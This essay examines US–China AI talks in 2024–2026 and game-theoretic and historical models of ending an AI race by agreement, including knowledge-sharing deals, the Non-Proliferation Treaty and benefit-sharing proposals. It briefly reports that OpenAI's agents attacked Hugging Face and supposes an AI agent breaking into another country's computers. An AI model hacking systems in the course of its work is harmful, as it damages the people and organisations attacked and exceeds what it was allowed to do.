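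China's complaints about hegemony are partly self-interested, since its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. A country that is behind has good reason to favour rules that give everyone access to the technology, and China might become less enthusiastic about sharing if it took the lead.

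### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Later that year Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the talks.

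The two countries discussed AI again during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the talks would take place by November.

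According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and its own statement kept referring to artificial intelligence.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country.

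In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still setting up the incident channel. None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI.

### Whether a narrowing gap led to the talks

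The talks came after the American lead had shrunk a great deal from its 2023 level, and having a closer rival may have made Washington more willing to negotiate. A leading country may see little to gain from talking until its rival is nearly level and has more to offer. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks safety talks go best when the American lead is large. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues along similar lines in VOA's report that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He says the modest results of the September summit may be nearly all the relationship can support.

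The timing of talks between the two governments doesn't clearly support either view. They met in Geneva in 2024, before DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American models on Arena. They did not resume talks when it did, in February 2025, but by then the United States had a new president. They agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, when the gap had probably widened again slightly.

Other events could explain the timing better. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month before the May summit, which made AI-assisted hacking an urgent concern for both governments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The two countries were also negotiating tariffs and had a trade truce to extend, so AI may have reached the agenda partly because their leaders were already meeting. Because there is only one pair of countries to study and so much changed at once, no one can tell how much the gap contributed.

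An incident channel is also a weak test of whether rivals will restrain themselves. It doesn't slow either country's progress in AI, so both might want one however large the lead is. The size of the lead would matter much more if either side proposed a limit on how fast AI is developed.

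## Can a dominant actor end the race by agreement?

If the United States proposed a limit on how fast AI develops, China would probably want something in return, because an equal limit on both countries would leave it behind. The further ahead the leader is, the more money, technology and protection it can offer. But a laggard that accepts the offer and stops racing may fall too far behind to punish the leader for breaking the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other countries, argues that a country close to a decisive strategic advantage could abandon nearly all its commitments with few consequences. Other countries that expected this might refuse deals they would otherwise want, even if they were wrong.

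Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down without exchanging anything, but a leader often slows down only if it expects its rival to follow. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could instead share knowledge with a laggard in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

### A deal in discoveries

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states build up AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. In each period, a state can give up one unit of payoff to do research, which may produce a discovery. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of those that only it has. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and, in every later period, benefits the winner and harms the loser.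 Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states, whoever is responsible.

Under the deal, only the leader does research, and the laggard lets it reach the breakthrough first. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both stop cooperating, which usually means racing. The deal reduces accidents because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

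In one of the cases Stafford and Trager modelled, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 per period, and losing is worth −4. They found that the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The table, calculated from their assumptions, shows how much each side gains by keeping the deal instead of starting a race, in periods of research spending.

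| Leader's gap in discoveries | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | +3.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | +7.8 | −1.2 | The leader stops sharing |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win a race that it would rather keep its discoveries, since each discovery it gives away reduces its future benefits by about 8.6. At a gap of 2, the leader accepts this loss to avoid extra accidents and the risk of losing the race.

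Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal even when it is only one discovery behind, but the leader refuses to share however far behind the laggard is, because it has less to fear from a race.

When early discoveries are worth less, a large gap makes peace easier. With the other numbers unchanged, a laggard far enough behind drops out without any deal if a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period, because research is no longer worthwhile. Between 0.33 and 0.5, such a laggard would keep researching if it received nothing, so the leader would share with it however large the gap, mainly to prevent accidents. Above 0.5, a leader far enough ahead stops sharing. If early discoveries are valuable enough, no deal can last, whatever the gap.

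The American contest with China looks more like the case in the table, because AI companies already earn money from each new model and both governments think the final stakes are high. If so, Anthropic's view that safety talks go best when the American lead is large may be only partly right, since a large lead could make China more willing to sign an agreement but America less willing to keep it. Nobody knows how many months correspond to two discoveries, so we can't use the model to judge whether the present lead is too large or too small.

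### Why payments unravel

Paying the laggard to stay out, instead of sharing technology with it, can fail because the laggard can foresee when the payments will stop. Suppose Birch would give up for good once it was six discoveries behind. If Alder pays Birch every year but shares nothing, the gap grows, and at six discoveries Alder can stop paying without restarting the race. Birch foresees this and plans to resume racing at five, while it still has a chance. Alder then has no reason to pay Birch at five, so Birch plans to resume at four, and the same reasoning can undo the deal all the way back to the first payment. A single large payment is no better, because Birch could take the money and keep racing.

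If Alder shares its discoveries instead, Birch is no further behind in the tenth year than in the first. Birch can still threaten to resume racing, which gives Alder a reason to keep its promise.

Payments can work if discoveries are rare, since Birch might collect them for a long time before the gap grew too large. Stafford and Trager also found cases where payments work and sharing doesn't. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. In their model, every discovery at the frontier is equally likely to be the breakthrough, so neither side can tell when the race is about to end. A real leader that knew it was one step from winning would have much less reason to keep sharing.

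Either side might also cheat. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret while still receiving technology. It can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. The deal can survive if accidents are harmful enough or the breakthrough is expected to take a long time, because secret research is then not worth the expense. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes too few discoveries may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

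The model leaves out sabotage and military attack. It also doesn't let states trade speed for safety, although Stafford and Trager expect that a deal would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

The IAEA in the paper's title is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager treat this exchange as a real example of the deal they model.

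By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology, without that bargain. Many countries objected that the ban would permanently divide the world into those with nuclear weapons and those without. Several of the objectors had some leverage, since American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that they could develop nuclear weapons within ten years. The superpowers began revising the treaty in 1967. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

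Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Some countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to offer them something, while most were far enough away that help with nuclear energy was worth having. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states might grow rapidly within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because some countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

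Historians and political scientists disagree about both the bargain and its results. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries that did not join. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading other countries to accept the treaty.

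A more serious objection is that civilian help spread the ability to build bombs. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggesting that countries that received technical help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that some countries joined to get civilian technology, which, after India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers offered only to members of non-proliferation agreements.

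These findings can all be true. Civilian knowledge may make a bomb easier to build, while the fear of losing foreign supplies discourages countries from starting a weapons programme. The two effects are hard to separate because countries that want a bomb may seek more help, and countries that don't may be more willing to join. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, admits in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the system failed to stop several countries, but still considers it a rare source of stability.

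The treaty also didn't end the race between the two leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s, and in 1991 they signed a separate treaty that limited each side to about 6,000 deployed warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a better model for an offer from the United States and China to other countries than for an offer from the United States to China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise describes shared AI resources and technology as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront.

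### A leader that binds itself

In Stafford and Trager's model, only the threat of a race makes the leader keep its word. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes how a dominant state can also earn trust by joining institutions that limit its power. He compares what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it won't dominate or abandon them.

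After 1945 the United States helped create the United Nations, NATO, a security treaty with Japan and the Bretton Woods institutions, which managed the world's monetary system. These institutions gave weaker countries a say and made it harder for the United States to use its power arbitrarily. A country that lost a dispute could expect its loss to be limited and temporary. In a review, Roland (2003) quotes Ikenberry's view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

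Ikenberry thinks a bigger gap in power makes such an arrangement easier, because a very strong state can give up short-term gains for a lasting order and weaker states are more eager for rules that restrain it. In the table, a bigger gap makes the leader break its promise. The results differ because Ikenberry's leader has already won and wants other countries to cooperate for decades, while Stafford and Trager's leader is still racing for a breakthrough after which it needs nothing from its rival. A leader in AI would behave more like Ikenberry's if it expected to need other countries' markets, materials or consent even after it had won.

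A dominant state can still leave any institution it has joined. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Ikenberry himself writes that after 1945 the United States tried to tie other states down while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO bind states in the way Ikenberry claims.

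Ikenberry answers that ties between governments deepen over time and become harder to replace, especially among democracies. That offers less hope for an agreement with China. In his account of 1815, a proposed security guarantee failed largely because undemocratic states could not make binding commitments. He does argue that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders, who accepted a united Germany inside NATO at the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was weak by then and had few alternatives.

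### What a credible offer would contain

Recent proposals for sharing AI's benefits differ in how easily the leader could take back what it gave. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. It suggests that a credible promise to share could make losing the race less damaging and so give those behind less reason to race. A smaller stake gave Birch less reason to race against Alder in the same way.

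A leader can most safely share its models by offering access over the internet, because it can monitor how others use them and cut off access at any time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best. But a rival that had given up its own programme in exchange for access would have neither if the leader withdrew that access. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that had planned around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

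Regularly giving a rival the files of older models would come closer to Stafford and Trager's deal, since the rival could use them to resume its own work. But the leader couldn't take the files back, and they would be easier to misuse. If the leader shared too much, the gap might also shrink until the rival preferred to race. Stafford and colleagues found in their other model of the race that a hostile laggard takes the most risk when it is fairly close behind.

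*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that money or access probably wouldn't persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. The United States might also have to share power, for example by giving China military technology or a say in how the United States uses its best models. The essay suggests that China could pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Each side could also place valuable resources in escrow with a third party and lose them if it cheated. But a paused programme would lose staff and fall out of date, so China's threat to restart would weaken unless China kept receiving new knowledge. The prospect of losing resources in escrow also might not deter a leader on the verge of a decisive advantage.

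Sharing control of the technology might be harder to undo. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* considers a joint project based on Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A reply in the paper's online discussion suggests dividing a model's files into encrypted pieces and distributing them among the founding members. If no member had every piece, the strongest one couldn't leave with the model, although it could still train another. Forethought leaves voting shares, the division of benefits and enforcement to later work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says firm commitments to share benefits are probably infeasible for technical reasons, and proposes research on looser ones.

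An agreement might not require the leader to concede anything if it prevented a disaster both sides feared. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares an agreement that preserves the current balance of power with a race that one side eventually wins unless a catastrophe harms both.

Suppose a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, which leaves everyone with nothing, and otherwise gives the winner 100 and the loser nothing. A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided expects 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, and the laggard expects 24. The leader would reject an equal split of the 100, but both would gain from an agreement that gave the leader 65 and the laggard 35. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it would expect 76 from racing and would want to abandon that agreement. A dominant leader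 can therefore accept only a very unequal deal, and it may demand to renegotiate if its lead grows.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe AI applications available. The limits would apply to everyone, which would stop the gap between the two countries from growing. The proposal includes verification because the two countries don't trust each other. China would remain behind, but it would rely less on American promises if inspectors could show that the United States had stopped too.

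Companies might be able to make smaller deals. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models an intermediary that helps AI laboratories pool data and computing power. The intermediary charges a fee to offset the extra danger from faster progress, and a laboratory that tries to bypass it risks exclusion from future deals. That threat works only while laboratories expect to need those deals, so a laboratory that thought it was about to win the race would have little reason to fear exclusion, much like a state in the same position. The paper concludes that the scheme should start before AI progress becomes too fast.

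Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that the world lacks systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). A fund could help countries that have no prospect of building the most advanced AI, but it would give China little reason to stop trying to build it. The US–China dialogue has so far dealt with safety testing and serious incidents, not with what either country would accept in return for slowing down.
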